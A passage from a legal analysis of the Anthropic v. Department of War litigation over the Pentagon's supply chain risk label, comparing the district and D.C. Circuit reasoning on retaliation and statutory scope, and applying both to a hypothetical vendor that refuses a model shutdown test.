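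That reply is fair for a system the military expects to use for years. But it applies to every company that trains AI models, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic was a greater risk than its competitors. The majority found part of the explanation in Anthropic's conduct. The Pentagon had cited the company's refusal of the term and a report that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. According to Lin's order, it was undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he didn't object to that use.

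The courts also disagreed about whether the government should have heard from Anthropic before acting. Lin found no emergency that justified acting first. Katsas thought the Pentagon could act first and hear from Anthropic afterwards. He also thought any failure to follow the statute's notice rules had done no harm, because Hegseth later considered and rejected the company's objections.

### Refusal or advocacy

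Katsas used a similar test for retaliation. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his reasoning. He agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech and that the exclusion was a serious enough harm to support a claim. But he found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential to national security, not because of its advocacy.

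Katsas relied mainly on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract in 2025 and tried to expand the relationship. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when the talks broke down. Katsas acknowledged the insults in Hegseth's post but thought it was mainly about access to Claude, and he wrote that the "nub of this dispute was contractual".

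The timeline supports him less than it first appears to. Anthropic's advocacy and its two limits were both old by February 2026. The change was that Anthropic publicly rejected a new demand, so it is hard to separate the refusal from the criticism by timing alone.

Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's view more than Lin's. On February 24, Hegseth said he would impose the label if Anthropic did not accept the term, and he did not ask the company to stop criticising him. Michael's memorandum supports Lin's view more. He wrote that the risk rose both when Anthropic insisted on its terms and when it took the dispute to the press. The passage that Reason reproduces responds to Hegseth's post but does not discuss Michael's complaint about the press.

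The evidence suggests that the government had both motives, so much depends on whether it can prove that it would have acted anyway. It might be able to prove this for the exclusion from military systems, since Hegseth wanted every AI vendor to accept the term. It would have more trouble with the wider measures, because a civilian agency that used Claude to summarise documents did not need permission to use it in autonomous weapons.

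### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on statutory grounds and did not decide the free speech claim. The law lists "manipulate" beside phrases such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that the law covers only subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

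Henderson also worried that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her reading fits the whole list better, because a law aimed at sabotage is an odd way to settle a licence dispute.

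### The appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling and precedent.

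Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. He noted that the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

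In the California case, the government had appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit in April. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit. Lin's August ruling has since superseded the March order, so any further appeal would concern the August ruling. The Ninth Circuit had apparently not ruled on the dispute by early December.

If it does, the government will probably cite *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026). In that case, the talking points accompanying the disputed order contained hostile remarks, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the retaliation claim because the government would have issued the order anyway. Lin distinguished the case because the hostile language about Anthropic was in the measures themselves.

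Both rulings can remain in effect for now. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 law, but the government may not enforce Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic or the president's ban.

### Whether refusing a term is speech

Lin protected Anthropic's explanation of its limits, and Katsas protected its advocacy, but neither court held that refusing a contract term is itself speech. This fits *FAIR* and Dorf's example of the animal traps, in which explaining a refusal did not turn the refusal into speech.

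The judges treated Amodei's February 26 statement differently because he used it both to refuse the term and to explain why. Katsas listed it as the "final, public refusal" that ended the talks. Lin treated it as public criticism that the government punished the next day. A vendor in a similar dispute might do better to send the agency a short, private refusal and publish its criticism separately. If officials then accepted the refusal and reacted only to the criticism, their motive would be much easier to prove.

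### Declining to buy and punishing

The Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic and bought another company's model. Losing a contract this way leaves a vendor roughly where it would have been if it had never sold to the government. If officials also label the vendor a national security risk, it may be worse off because its private customers may leave too, so the label looks more like a penalty than a refusal to buy.

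Katsas also treated the exclusion as more than an ordinary purchasing decision, since he accepted that it was a serious harm. He upheld it because he believed the Pentagon's security reason. Lin examined a similar reason, found that officials' conduct contradicted it, and concluded that it was a pretext. The two judges therefore disagree mainly about how closely courts should check a security reason when officials have also complained about a company's speech.

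The trash hauler's case established that even a simple refusal to buy can violate the First Amendment if the motive is to punish speech. The size of the government's response is evidence of its motive, because an agency that just wants a different product has little reason to stop other agencies from buying the one it rejected.

### The vendor's other business

Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its civilian customers' emails. The government conceded that no statute allowed this and did not defend that part of the post. Even section 3252 would not have authorized it, because the Pentagon's regulations exclude equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract.

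The D.C. Circuit upheld a narrower restriction, which covers Claude's use in the Pentagon's information systems, whether the department or a contractor puts it there. It limits other companies' choices only in their work for the military. Katsas did not require Hegseth to examine each contractor's use separately, and accepted that he could make a "clean break".

The president's ban falls between these two. It covered only the government's own use of Claude, but it applied to agencies that had no part in the dispute. Lin held that it was retaliatory. Without evidence of retaliation, a president would have a better case for a single policy across all agencies, though he would still need authority under the purchasing laws.

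The same distinctions matter for the whole-company clause. An agency may refuse a model its vendor has not tested, and under the D.C. Circuit's ruling the Pentagon may sometimes keep that model out of its contractors' military work. Neither ruling lets an agency use its contracts to cut the vendor off from private customers.

### A vendor that refuses a safety test

Suppose a later secretary of defence requires every AI vendor to test, before delivery, whether its model stops when an operator tells it to. One vendor refuses, and its chief executive says in interviews that the test is useless and that the government exaggerates the dangers of AI. The Pentagon then excludes the vendor.

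The requirement itself is valid for the same reasons as the test clause, so the vendor would have to argue that the Pentagon excluded it because of the interviews.

Under Katsas's reasoning, the vendor would probably lose. The Pentagon would say that it excluded the vendor for refusing an essential term. If it had kept buying from the vendor through years of similar criticism and acted only after the refusal, the timeline would look much like Anthropic's. An angry post by the secretary would not change the result if the post was mainly about the test.

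The 2018 law fits these facts less well, because a vendor that skips a test does not restrict any use of its model, whereas Anthropic's limits would have denied the military some uses of Claude. But this vendor also trains each new version of its model, and Katsas thought good intentions were irrelevant, so the Pentagon could make a plausible case. Henderson would probably reject it, because refusing a test openly is not sabotage. Ordinary purchasing rules would still let the Pentagon decline to buy the model.

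Lin's reasoning would protect the interviews but would not give the vendor a right to sell an untested model. If the Pentagon only rejected the vendor's bid, *Pickering* balancing would apply. The Pentagon could win by showing that it rejects every untested model, including those from vendors that have said nothing about the test. Its case would be weaker if an official had written that the vendor became a threat partly because of its "hostile" interviews.

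| What the government does after the refusal | Likely result under Lin's reasoning | Likely result under Katsas's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the untested model, as it does for every vendor | Lawful | Lawful |
| Designates the vendor a supply chain risk, citing only the missing test | No retaliation, but section 3252 does not cover an open refusal | No retaliation, and the 2018 law may cover it |
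| Designates the vendor, citing both the missing test and the interviews | Unlawful unless the government proves it would have acted anyway | Probably lawful if the refusal was the real cause |
| Also forbids military contractors to have any dealings with the vendor | Unlawful | Not decided, but the government has conceded that it lacks this power |

An administration that wanted strict safety terms might therefore find the D.C. Circuit's ruling useful, even if it thought the government had treated Anthropic badly. But it would not need that ruling to enforce an ordinary safety test. Lin's reasoning is compatible with such a test if the agency announces it in advance, applies it to every vendor, and responds to a refusal by buying something else.

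The Pentagon would also be wise to have someone other than its negotiator assess the risk. Michael negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum against it, although the Pentagon's own regulations assigned the assessment to a different official. An independent assessment that discussed only the missing test would make the vendor's retaliation claim much harder to prove.

A civilian agency would have less claim to judges' deference on national security, but it would rarely need that deference because it could refuse delivery under the test clause. It would create a free speech problem only if it then punished the vendor for mocking the test.
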